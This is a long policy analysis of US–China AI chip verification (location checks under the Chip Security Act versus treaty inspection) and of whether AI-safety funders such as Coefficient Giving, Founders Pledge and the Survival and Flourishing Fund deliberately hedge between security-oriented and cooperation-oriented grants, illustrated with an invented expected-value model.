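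The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Besides pings, a July 2025 draft, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allows periodic audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, or another method that the department approves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the committee's version still treats audits and pings as alternatives. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that owners could hide evidence before a "periodic" audit. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice, and borrowing that practice from arms control would improve this anti-smuggling law.

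The industry disputes whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its new rule for neoclouds supports Foster's account.

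Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. He estimates up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass. His estimate doesn't separate location checks from the other proposals, which would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment.

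### The same signal under a treaty

Now suppose China has declared a data centre near Shanghai under the imagined agreement, and the chip is there. A server in the city sends the same message and gets a signed reply within a millisecond. This means the chip is within 150 km, which supports China's declaration. If no reply arrives, China can explain that the chip is under repair, and the United States can ask to inspect it.

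An export enforcer would treat a restricted chip found in Shanghai as evidence of a crime, while a treaty verifier would treat it as evidence of compliance. The verifier worries instead about undeclared chips, which send no signal. Finding them would take factory records, intelligence or informants.

A treaty would also have to cover chips that the American system leaves out. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, but China would presumably demand checks on chips in the United States too. Nvidia's tool monitors only Nvidia's chips, so Chinese-made chips would need an equivalent that American inspectors could trust.

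### Where the two uses part

An exporter can make a location check a condition of sale without the Chinese government's agreement, though the foreign buyer may shop elsewhere. A treaty would require China's consent, and China could later withdraw. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that Nvidia's tool was optional when the company first described it. An honest cloud company might have installed it anyway, but a smuggler had good reason to refuse. Even a compulsory check can conflict with foreign law. A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the Commerce Department to explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict data transfers abroad.

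Control of the signing keys matters just as much. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence uses the company's own attestation service to confirm the integrity of its chips. That suits American enforcement, but under a treaty, a company subject to American law would be certifying whether China had complied. China could reasonably fear a false accusation. Each side would need to be able to check the signatures itself without being able to forge them.

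A chip that obeys remote commands might be able to shut down as well as report its position. Nvidia has denied that its software contains a "kill switch", according to Wccftech. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Officials enforcing export controls would probably prefer a switch that the US government could operate alone.

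Location checks can leak military and commercial secrets, and a list of chip sites could be used to choose targets for sabotage. Nvidia's tool also monitors power use and temperature, and a verifier could use the power readings to estimate how hard the chips were working. The Open Skies Treaty offers one way to limit what a check reveals. It let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. A treaty on chips could similarly let verifiers learn that a chip was within 150 km of a server without learning the chip's address.

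China would probably not accept American chips as the only means of verifying its compliance, and the United States would have the same doubts about relying on a Chinese chip's own reports. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification and say that insecure chips may need replacing. They suggest that rivals could instead keep existing chips and attach devices that both sides have examined. For new chips, they propose open designs and scans to confirm that the finished hardware matches the design.

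The difference extends to informants. The Senate has passed a bill offering whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines from smuggling cases, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The US government can pay and protect people who report a smuggler in the United States. A Chinese engineer who reported a treaty violation might need protection from the Chinese government, which a cash reward would not provide.

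One proposal brings the two uses closer together. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could block military uses without banning sales to whole countries. A Chinese company might agree to intrusive checks in return for chips it could not otherwise buy. But Americans could still hold the keys, and the arrangement would place no limits on American AI.

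### What rivals could research together

In a paper the Carnegie Endowment published in April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues examine whether rivals could safely do this research together. They look at four fields in which cooperation was emerging or had prominent supporters, and consider whether cooperation in each would advance AI everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or create openings for sabotage. The table summarises their assessments.

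| Field | General AI progress | Relative gain for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in many areas | Avoidable when both sides already know the facts | A concern for chip hardware and inspections | Hidden flaws could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Little risk on established topics | Minimal where knowledge is shared | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct route, but states may bend standards in their favour |
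| Infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Especially open to misuse and tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | A concern when sharing ways to draw out a model's full abilities | A concern in fields such as cyberattack | Limited for shared tests, greater for joint testing |

The ranking of verification and protocols as the safer fields is based on reasoning from the technology and past cases, without a survey, an experiment or numerical scores, so another group could weigh the same risks differently. It also does not compare the benefits of cooperation in each field.

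Bucknall and colleagues' favourable view of verification applies least well to chip hardware. They warn that joint work on such hardware could require detailed knowledge of existing chips. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest developing the system in the open and paying people who find flaws. Proving how much computation a training run used is safer, because the proof need not improve the model.

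Both sides have shown some interest in such work. The paper notes that Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a possible field for cooperation at a Track II dialogue in Venice, held by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear verification methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms-control agreements. Neither case shows that Beijing would accept checks on its AI chips.

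### Who pays, and what the money decides

Funding for verification research is hard to separate from other grants. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge support for only one author, from a British public research fellowship and a JPMC research award. But their employers include RAND, the Carnegie Endowment, IAPS, GovAI, the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, all of which Open Philanthropy has funded. Its grant to the Oxford initiative for technical governance most closely matches this work. The RAND gifts and the general support for IAPS may also have paid for some of it, though the public grant entries do not mention verification.

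The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.1 million round for chip hardware, to which the Future of Life Institute contributed, is the most clearly relevant funding. Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch AI helps less directly, since *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch's data on who owns AI chips and on large data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund future research. A tamper-proof server case could be equally useful to an inspector whichever of these funders paid for it.

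A grant for components like that case can remove the need to choose between the two aims, but a grant for a complete location-checking system mostly postpones the choice. Once Nvidia holds the keys and only exported chips have to report, the system suits American enforcement. Turning it into a treaty system would mean sharing control of the keys and extending the checks to American data centres and Chinese chips. Those changes are partly technical, but they also need a political agreement that more engineering would not produce.

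Postponing the choice between policies can still be useful to a donor who doesn't know which will do more good. The technical methods take years to develop, and governments that want an agreement in a crisis will have to use whatever already exists. Paying for public designs, keys that no single government controls, and tests with Chinese researchers can also keep the treaty option open, much more than paying for pings to an American company's server would.

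The donor may have little say in which mechanisms are eventually used. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department will choose the ones exported chips must carry, with the aim of stopping smuggling.

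## Is the mix a deliberate hedge?

Verification tools can serve either a treaty or an export ban, but many grants clearly favour one or the other. A donor who can't tell whether rivalry will last or a deal is possible could fund both kinds, so that some of its money does good either way. It could also fund neither, or pay for research that might settle the question. Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge have both published reasons for spreading their grants, and both have used the word "hedge". In those statements, neither describes a plan to hedge between lasting rivalry and a deal with China.

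### Sign uncertainty and the 2020 essay

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 essay on its AI governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser explained why the organisation found it hard to choose goals. He wanted "intermediate goals", changes that would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI (software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution). For many candidates, he was unsure both whether a grant could achieve the goal and whether achieving it would help or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might favour states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might improve politics by speeding up economic growth but leave too little time to make the systems safe.

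A footnote to the essay describes a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of almost no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units and each unit costs $100,000, even though the grant is as likely to succeed as before. Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm often lowers its expected value so much that Open Philanthropy does not prioritise it.

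That is a reason to abstain. A donor who hedges accepts two grants that could each do harm and counts on one doing good when the other does damage. Muehlhauser instead described four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy tended to fund:

- research on how AI may develop and which goals would help, for example at GovAI
- research and advocacy for goals it had come to believe in, such as better ways to be confident that an advanced system will behave as intended
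- building up the field, for example through scholarships and career advice
- better-informed training and advice for governments and companies, especially on subjects such as technological competition between great powers, through CSET and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

Muehlhauser presented CSET, which accounts for most of the money in Coefficient Giving's security column, as a source of better advice for decision-makers. He did not describe it as a bet on lasting rivalry that grants for dialogue would offset.

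He also listed work that he suspected had already helped, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it. The list includes papers on ways to cooperate over AI, such as Imbrie and Kania's brief for CSET, as well as Saif Khan's analysis of the chip supply chain. So one person involved in the grantmaking had considered both kinds of work together, as a planned hedge requires. But he gave the same reason for valuing both, which was that each had probably improved the odds slightly, though usually with some doubt about whether it had helped or hurt.

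Open Philanthropy's grants fit this approach fairly well. Less than 1% of the money listed earlier went to grants whose entries clearly name a security or cooperation activity, while most of the rest supported institutions, training and broad research. The funder may have avoided contested goals and paid for knowledge and skilled people instead, though that motive is inferred. But general support can't keep a funder neutral, because grantees may pursue contested goals themselves. For example, in a report for CNAS, which Coefficient Giving supported, Remler called for tighter controls on China.

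Muehlhauser has since listed those controls, which cover chips and chip-making equipment, among examples of what was "arguably" concrete progress on the worst risks from AI. His other examples, given in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as lukeprog, included the network of government AI safety institutes and the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act. He was giving a personal view and said that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view. A grantmaker who believes that the controls probably help can fund their enforcement without needing to offset it with a second grant.

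### What Founders Pledge means by hedging

Founders Pledge lists "Hedging against Political Change" among its reasons for funding Track II dialogues. In its example, official and unofficial talks about a dangerous technology are both making progress two years before an American presidential election. The president loses, and the successor has no interest in talking to rivals. The unofficial talks continue, perhaps with some of the officials who just lost their jobs. When the White House changes hands again four years later, diplomats can resume without starting from scratch. Founders Pledge compares this to a shadow cabinet, the team that an opposition party keeps ready for government.

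This hedge is against uncertainty about who will govern the United States, and all the money goes to cooperation. Founders Pledge also recommends including right-leaning participants, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. It admits that the hedge could fail if an administration made it difficult to hold talks with China at all.

The value of such a hedge is hard to measure. Henry Kissinger, for example, attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. In 1967 a Czech contact surprised him by saying that the Soviet Union feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later Kissinger became National Security Advisor and could act on the idea. Founders Pledge uses the story to show that unofficial contacts can become useful when politics changes, but concedes that Kissinger might have reached the same policy without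 such contacts.

Unofficial contact also continued through a recent cooling in official relations. According to China Focus, American policy moved within a year from governing AI and managing shared risks to deregulation and technological competition. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare domestic rules for advanced AI and discuss international coordination. Six months later the two governments agreed to start their own dialogue, though the sequence doesn't show that the unofficial contact helped cause the agreement.

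Founders Pledge also discusses the danger that dialogues will give one group of experts too much influence over policy. In that context, it says that funders' portfolios should reflect "a diversity of viewpoints" and cover as many possible solutions as they can. It adds that a funder with high confidence in a particular community of experts need not diversify. The advice could extend to security-oriented experts, but Founders Pledge does not propose dividing money between work that favors rivalry and work that favors a deal.

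Talks can also be useful while rivalry continues. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former US official told Founders Pledge that China raised this fear in unofficial and semi-official dialogues, and that word reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to deny that an attack was imminent. The claim about the dialogues comes from one unnamed interviewee. Founders Pledge adds that a dialogue may show that the other side is dishonest or hostile, which would help those planning for competition. A donor that accepts these arguments could fund talks even if it expected no deal.

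### Coefficient Giving's newer statements

Coefficient Giving has come closest to describing its AI grants as a hedge in a March 2026 letter from its chief executive, Alexander Berger. He wrote that it was pursuing "a diversified approach to AI giving, spreading our bets", that it had no single theory of how to make AI go well, and that it was supporting work that seemed "robustly good across many different futures".

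Spreading bets and choosing robust work are different strategies. A hedge can include a grant that does badly if a deal is possible, as long as another grant makes up for it, while a robust grant should do reasonably well either way. Verification hardware that both an export enforcer and a treaty inspector could use might be robust. A campaign for tighter chip controls would be robust only if the controls also helped if China were ready to agree to limits. Berger did not say which futures he had in mind. The surrounding passage is about how soon very powerful AI might arrive, and it does not mention China.

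Later in 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking used the word "hedge", writing that most of the AI teams hedge "across different possible timelines" while a separate team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

Coefficient Giving also hedges against changes in American politics. Its summer 2026 recruitment notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, sought people who could build cross-party support for AI governance that "survives changes in power". Founders Pledge has a similar worry about elections, but Coefficient Giving's notice concerns coalitions inside the United States.

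### A model of the donor's choice

A model with invented numbers can show when a hedge between rivalry and a deal would make sense. Suppose rivalry persists with probability 0.6 and a deal is feasible with probability 0.4. A donor that spends its whole budget on security work gains 10 units of benefit if rivalry persists and loses 4 if a deal is feasible, perhaps because the work damages relations that could have improved. A donor that spends its whole budget on cooperation loses 1 if rivalry persists, because talks achieve little and may leak information, and gains 12 if a deal is feasible.

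Funding only security work has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −4) = 4.4. Funding only cooperation work has an expected value of (0.6 × −1) + (0.4 × 12) = 4.2. An even split yields 4.5 under rivalry and 4 if a deal is feasible, so its expected value is 4.3.

| Use of the budget | Rivalry persists | Deal feasible | Expected value | With diminishing returns | If security work makes a deal less likely |
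|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All security | 10 | −4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Even split | 4.5 | 4 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| All cooperation | −1 | 12 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The numbers in the first three columns and the last column are based on the assumption that half the money buys half the effect. On that assumption, the even split removes almost all the risk but lowers expected value by 0.1 units, so a donor who cares only about expected value should put everything into security.

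Investors often pay to reduce risk because a second million matters less to them than the first. A donor has less reason to, since the hundredth life saved matters as much as the first. Open Philanthropy had also stated its commitment to "hits-based giving", which accepts a high chance of failure for a chance of very large success. In the 2020 essay, Muehlhauser accepted that perhaps none of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants would ever match the work behind the Nunn–Lugar programme. A funder with that attitude would not normally give up expected value for a steadier result.

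The donor may still distrust its own estimates. Security has the higher expected value only if the probability of rivalry is above about 0.593, and nobody can forecast relations between the United States and China that precisely. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, expected value ranges from 3.0 to 5.8 for security, from 5.5 down to 2.9 for cooperation, and only from 4.25 to 4.35 for the even split. A strict maximiser would act on its best estimate anyway, but a cautious board might give up 0.1 units of expected value for protection against a bad estimate.

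#### When each extra dollar does less

Diminishing returns are a stronger reason to split the budget. Suppose the effect of each kind of work, good or bad, grows with the square root of its share of the budget. Half the budget then produces about 71% of the effect of the whole. An even split yields (0.71 × 4.4) + (0.71 × 4.2), or about 6.1, compared with 4.4 for security alone and 4.2 for cooperation alone. The best division gives security about 52%, but it is barely better than an even split.

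This result doesn't depend on the donor wanting to avoid risk. With two safe grants worth 4.4 and 4.2, a donor would divide the money the same way. A donor can therefore end up with a mixed portfolio just by putting each extra dollar where it does the most good.

Berger describes a similar rule in his letter. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes, and sometimes across them, by moving money to where the next dollar would do more good. He calls this approach "relatively strategy-agnostic", because an opportunity that is cost-effective enough should get funding. If there are good opportunities in both security-oriented and cooperation-oriented work, the rule would produce a mixed portfolio even if nobody at the funder had thought about balancing the two.

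#### When one grant undermines the other

So far the chance of a deal has been fixed. Suppose instead that spending the whole budget on security lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3, and that a deal is worth 20 units apart from the grants' effects. The security-only donor loses 2 units because a deal is less likely, but gains 1.4 because its grants do better under rivalry, which is now more likely. Its total is 4.4 − 2 + 1.4 = 3.8.

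The donor who splits the budget does half the damage and loses 1 unit, but recovers almost none of that loss because the portfolio does about equally well in both worlds. The total is about 3.3, which is lower than the total from funding only security or only cooperation. The hedge fails because half the money reduces the chance of the outcome that the other half depends on.

Diminishing returns can justify funding some security work even if it makes a deal less likely. Under both assumptions, an even split yields about 5.1, and the best division puts only about a quarter of the money into security. The right share would depend on how much security work reduces the chance of a deal and how quickly returns fall, but these figures are invented and can't be used to estimate either.

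#### Abstaining and finding out

Every option in the table beats doing nothing, which yields zero. But a real donor has other uses for its money. If research on making AI safe would yield 5 units, then with constant returns neither security, cooperation, nor any split between them would be worth funding, because any average of 4.4 and 4.2 is below 5.

Without the possible harms, security would be worth 6.0 and cooperation 4.8, so security would beat the research, which is worth 5. In this version of the model, sign uncertainty determines whether the funder makes the security grant at all, which is consistent with Muehlhauser's argument.

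Research into which world the donor is in could be worth more than a hedge. A donor who knew the answer would fund security under rivalry and cooperation when a deal was feasible. The expected value would be (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 12) = 10.8. Even a study that was right four times out of five would raise the expected value to 8.2, before subtracting the study's cost. No study of Chinese intentions is likely to be that reliable, and the answer might come too late to use. Still, the potential gain shows why a funder worried about sign uncertainty might pay for a think tank's analysis before backing either policy.

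The model's value for dialogue is probably too low if Founders Pledge is right that dialogue is useful during rivalry. If dialogue helped prevent crises and so gained 2 units under rivalry instead of losing 1, the expected value of cooperation would rise to 6.0. A donor facing constant returns would then put everything into cooperation, so a small change to one guess would remove the case for security grants.

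### What a planned hedge would leave behind

Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge have published enough about their decisions for readers to check for the three signs of a planned hedge: a stated rationale, a target for dividing the money, and rebalancing when the outlook changed.

#### A stated rationale

Coefficient Giving has explained its approach to AI timelines. It has acknowledged the uncertainty, said why short timelines have become more plausible, and set up a team under Claire Zabel to prepare for them. In its May 2026 recruitment notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, it also said that a senior recruit might help decide the division's "house view on AI timelines". In the statements discussed here, it gives no comparable account of China and doesn't say how likely it thinks a deal is or how grants on each side would offset one another.

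The same notice does show that one team worked on both security and cooperation. Muehlhauser's AI governance team was hiring US policy grantmakers, a specialist in protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, and a China specialist to support "useful cooperation between China and the West". The security specialist would also cover verification for international agreements. Coefficient Giving presented these roles as parts of a broad effort to govern advanced AI and did not explain what balance it wanted between them.

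Coefficient Giving's silence may be prudent. Announcing that it was backing both sides could make its Washington grantees look soft on China and its dialogues look like cover for American strategy. It could therefore have an internal plan that it prefers not to publish, but whether it does is unknown.

Founders Pledge, by contrast, has explained a hedge in writing, but it is a hedge against political change in the United States. In its 2025 report, it described the grant for IST to plan talks with China as an investment in dialogue "across the political divide", made before a crisis could rule such talks out.

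#### A target split

Coefficient Giving set no quota for security-oriented or cooperation-oriented work in its call for proposals on AI governance. It said it had no minimum or maximum number of applications to fund and would support any that cleared its general bar. It dealt with possible harm one project at a time, by asking whether applicants had identified the main ways their work could backfire. That process can screen out a risky export control project or a risky dialogue, but it doesn't ensure a balance between the two kinds of work.

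The listed grants also don't look like the result of a near-even target. When grants are sorted by institution, security work has received about 18 times as much funding as cooperation work since 2022. Under the model's square-root rule, that split would be best only if security work were worth about four times as much as cooperation work, and a funder that confident in security work would have little need to hedge.

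The inference is weak for two reasons. Dialogues cost less than think tanks and may run out of good uses for money sooner, so a small sum could be all a planner wanted to spend on them. The listed grants also cover only a small part of the relevant budget. Coefficient Giving says Muehlhauser's team moved more than $140 million in 2025. The listed grants from that year total about a sixth of that, and his team may not have made them all. A target for the whole portfolio might therefore not be visible in these grants.

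Founders Pledge divided its 2025 grants into diplomatic channels, research, and the capacity to reduce risks. It gave no intended share for any of them in its report, and the three headings don't separate security from cooperation.

#### Rebalancing after 2025

The change in American policy in 2025 is a natural test, because it should have made lasting rivalry seem more likely. Perry World House dates the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to that summer. If the probability of rivalry in the model rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the expected value of security rises to 5.8 and that of cooperation falls to 2.9. With diminishing returns, the best share for security rises from 52% to 80%.

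But not every hedger should react that way. With constant returns, a donor who wants the same result whatever happens would put about 48% of its money into security at any probability. The policy change may also have made private dialogue more valuable, because there was less official diplomacy to serve the same purpose. A hedger could sensibly keep the same split, shift money to security or shift money to dialogue, so the donor's explanation matters more than the direction of the change.

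Founders Pledge wrote that some observers had expected the new administration to favour arms control and international cooperation, but that events had cast doubt on the whole international order. In response, it kept its focus on defusing competition between great powers while trying new tactics and working in more countries. Its 2025 grants to IST, the Hoover Institution and CNAS were mostly adjustments to its cooperation work, and it did not present any of them as insurance against a deal failing.

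Coefficient Giving said it was spending more and deciding faster in 2026 mainly because transformative AI might arrive sooner than expected and because organisations needed time to prepare for a possible wave of new philanthropic money. Its explanation had nothing to do with American policy on China. The 2025 grants do not show a clear response to that policy either. Several date from the spring, before the AI Action Plan, including both the IST project on export controls and the renewal for Carnegie's research on international governance.

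Coefficient Giving gave an ordinary reason for its reorganisation of July 2026, though the change could look like a deliberate separation of the two sides. Muehlhauser had helped to recruit Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to take over US AI policy from him. Their two teams are divided by geography. Muehlhauser's team may still make some American grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes that Watney will eventually take over all of them. Before the reorganisation, Muehlhauser led a team responsible for both American policy and cooperation with China. Once Watney has taken over, any deliberate balance between the two will have to come from agreement between the teams or from someone above them.

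## Does the mix come from disagreement among the people who decide?

A funder that lets several people make separate decisions can end up with a mixed portfolio that none of them would have chosen. If one grantmaker funds only research on chip controls and a colleague funds only talks with Beijing, their employer supports both, and nobody has to weigh one against the other as they would in a planned hedge. Staff members may recommend their own grants, a grantee's leader may decide how to spend a gift, or a formula may combine the valuations of several outside evaluators.

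### Staff who recommend separate grants

Coefficient Giving's public records rarely show which staff member recommended a grant. In one run of ten database entries, on subjects from AI policy to farm animals, only the entry for the $6 million grant to RAND names a recommender, Trevor Levin of the AI Governance and Policy team. The same run includes the Oxford project on protecting AI from cyber theft, with no recommender named.

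One name in the grant records isn't enough to show a split between hawkish and cooperative staff. The records would have to show one person repeatedly recommending security grants and another repeatedly recommending dialogues. Even that pattern could come from a division of labour. Luke Muehlhauser's team advertised separate jobs for a China specialist to support cooperation with the West and for grantmakers to work on US policy. Whoever took the China job would presumably recommend dialogues, whatever their colleagues thought of export controls. To establish disagreement, we would also need to know that each recommender would have rejected the other's grants.

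The closest thing to evidence is Muehlhauser's remark that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view. That is consistent with disagreement about China, but he doesn't describe any.

### Money for a grantee's leader to allocate

Levin recommended the $6 million RAND gift, but RAND's president, Jason Matheny, chose to spend it on the Technology and Security Policy Center. Levin therefore needed to assess Matheny's judgement but didn't necessarily need a view on China. If a grantmaker hopes for work on crisis prevention but the recipient prefers to study deterrence, the money will pay for studies of deterrence.

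Jaan Tallinn has supported the same RAND centre through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but his grant named the centre in advance and let its managers choose the projects. General support always leaves such choices to the recipient, so a portfolio can become mixed even if everyone at the funder agrees. A funder might back CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment simply because both employ good analysts. It would then be paying for Remler's and Sheehan's conflicting views of Chinese AI regulation.

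### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines valuations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the best-documented method of turning disagreement into grants. Tallinn devised it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls it the S-process, short for "simulation process". The 2025 round worked as follows:

1. **Application.** Each organisation's application also counted as a request for a "speculation grant", an early award that a separate group of grantors makes from its own budgets. Applications closed on 2 May, and the grantors had until 16 May to decide. A speculation grant guaranteed that an application would be eligible for the main evaluation.
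2. **Choice of evaluators.** The fund drew up a list of candidates with Tallinn and invited some of them to serve as evaluators, or "recommenders". By default their names stayed private.
3. **Valuation.** The recommenders had to at least skim every application that had won a speculation grant. For each applicant they evaluated, they entered a curve in an app showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The first $100,000 might keep a group open, for example, while the fifth might achieve very little.
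4. **Discussion.** They met several times and could change their curves until the end of the last meeting.
5. **Deference.** Tallinn entered curves of his own, showing how much he valued deferring to each recommender.
6. **Simulation.** The app simulated many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders and calculated a grant for each applicant.
7. **Final say.** Tallinn could adjust the amounts, and he remained free to make grants that the process had not endorsed.

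The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders don't vote. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the system generally favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them like, and the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

Suppose three recommenders each direct $300,000 and rate three projects by how much good each dollar would do. For simplicity, assume that a dollar's value doesn't fall as a project gets more money.

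| | Chip controls | Talks with China | Testing AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Recommender B | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Recommender C | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A committee that went by the average would spend all $900,000 on testing. If each recommender funds their own favourite, each project gets $300,000. The portfolio then looks like a careful balance between confronting China and talking to it, although A thinks the talks are nearly worthless and B thinks the same of chip controls.

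#### The 2025 tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in 2025: six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. The fund defines a fair society as one in which morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and a free society as one in which people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. It worried that some values attract mainly left-leaning or right-leaning support, and that a search for bipartisan consensus would neglect them. It therefore gave freedom and fairness their own panels of people who hold those values, although all three panels could evaluate every eligible application.

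The fund also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves with equal weight. Its choices can be compared with those of the human panels.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $402,000 | $355,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
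| Simon Institute | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $351,000 | $230,000 | $43,000 | $96,000 |
| IAPS | $34,000 | $538,000 | $0 | $0 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

*These amounts include matching pledges.*

The results resemble the invented example. The synthetic mean included no money for RAND, which counts here as a security institution, or for the Simon Institute, which counts as a cooperation one. Both were funded through recommenders with stronger views. The largest recommendation in the synthetic mean was $676,000 for FAR.AI, which tests AI models among other things. In this round, the fund's mixed portfolio came largely from individual recommenders whose enthusiasm the whole group may not have shared.

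The zeros are hard to interpret, however, because a recommender may give nothing to a group they admire if others have already offered as much as it can use. The Freedom Track's zero for the Simon Institute could mean disapproval, indifference or satisfaction with the Main Track's $400,000. The Main Track by itself also supported both RAND and the Simon Institute, and the published figures don't show whether the same people wanted both.

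The choice of panel greatly affected the totals. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to give $2 million to $4 million, but its three recommenders, a quarter of the evaluators, accounted for $13.99 million of the $34.33 million recommended, or about 41%. They also accounted for more than 60% of the combined total for RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation. The Fairness Track recommended only $1.8 million, and none of it went to RAND, the foundation or the Simon Institute.

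Recommenders can also publicly disendorse a grant, which the fund then marks with an asterisk. In 2025 it marked only the grants to Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, not those to RAND, the Foundation for American Innovation or the Simon Institute. If the panel was divided over China, no member felt strongly enough to publicly disendorse the other side's grants. But a recommender could have given RAND a very low value without wanting to disendorse the grant.

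### The competition and caution frames

Holden Karnofsky described the underlying dispute in a 2021 essay, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In what he called the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people rush to build powerful AI and lose control of it. People who hold this view usually want slower development and better relations between states. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who controls the technology and whether the right country or company develops it first. This view tends to favour faster development and a more adversarial foreign policy.

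Karnofsky noted that an action that looks vital in one frame can look harmful in the other, and he worried that people would overrate competition by default. But he also wrote that he and many others saw some merit in both frames. A cautious person might even want one country to hurry, to gain a clear lead and then slow down to make its systems safe.

Karnofsky's essay therefore supports two explanations for a mixed portfolio. Colleagues who each adopt one frame could fund opposing work, or one person who takes both frames seriously could make the same grants because of their own doubts. Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time, described himself as taking both seriously. He doesn't say in the essay how his views affected particular grants.

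### Attempts to measure disagreement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked directly about funding in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey after Muehlhauser had written about how hard it was to know which goals would help. The researchers wrote to 229 people they had reason to consider knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future. They received 107 responses (47%) in October and November 2022.

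The survey had five parts:

- a "theory of victory", meaning the respondent's main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes
- the respondent's feelings about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals
- any other intermediate goals the respondent would suggest
- the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI
- when the respondent expected transformative AI.

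The researchers defined an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Their examples from global health were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa.

The second question is close to the decision a grantmaker makes. Two people could agree on how dangerous AI is and still react in opposite ways to funding the same goal. Different theories of victory would help explain why.

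The announcement, published in March 2023, gives no results, so it has no figures on how far respondents disagreed about goals that concern China. Rethink Priorities put those results in a separate folder and set conditions on sharing them. At first, readers had to request access, and a team member said they approved every request, usually within a day. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because it had reached the limit on individual invitations. The sharing conditions stayed in place.

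Even a wide spread of answers would describe the field, not the staff of any one funder. The researchers chose whom to ask, and more than half of those people did not reply. The answers are also old. Many respondents had little time to see the effects of the first broad US controls on advanced chips for China, introduced on 7 October 2022. A member of the Rethink Priorities team noted that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that greatly changed AI governance, and suggested that a new version might follow in a year or two.

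Some forum writers doubt that such surveys are the right way to settle the question. One argued that researchers should start from the final outcome they want and work backwards to the goals that would produce it. A survey can still show whether grantmakers' advisers agree, even if the majority is wrong.

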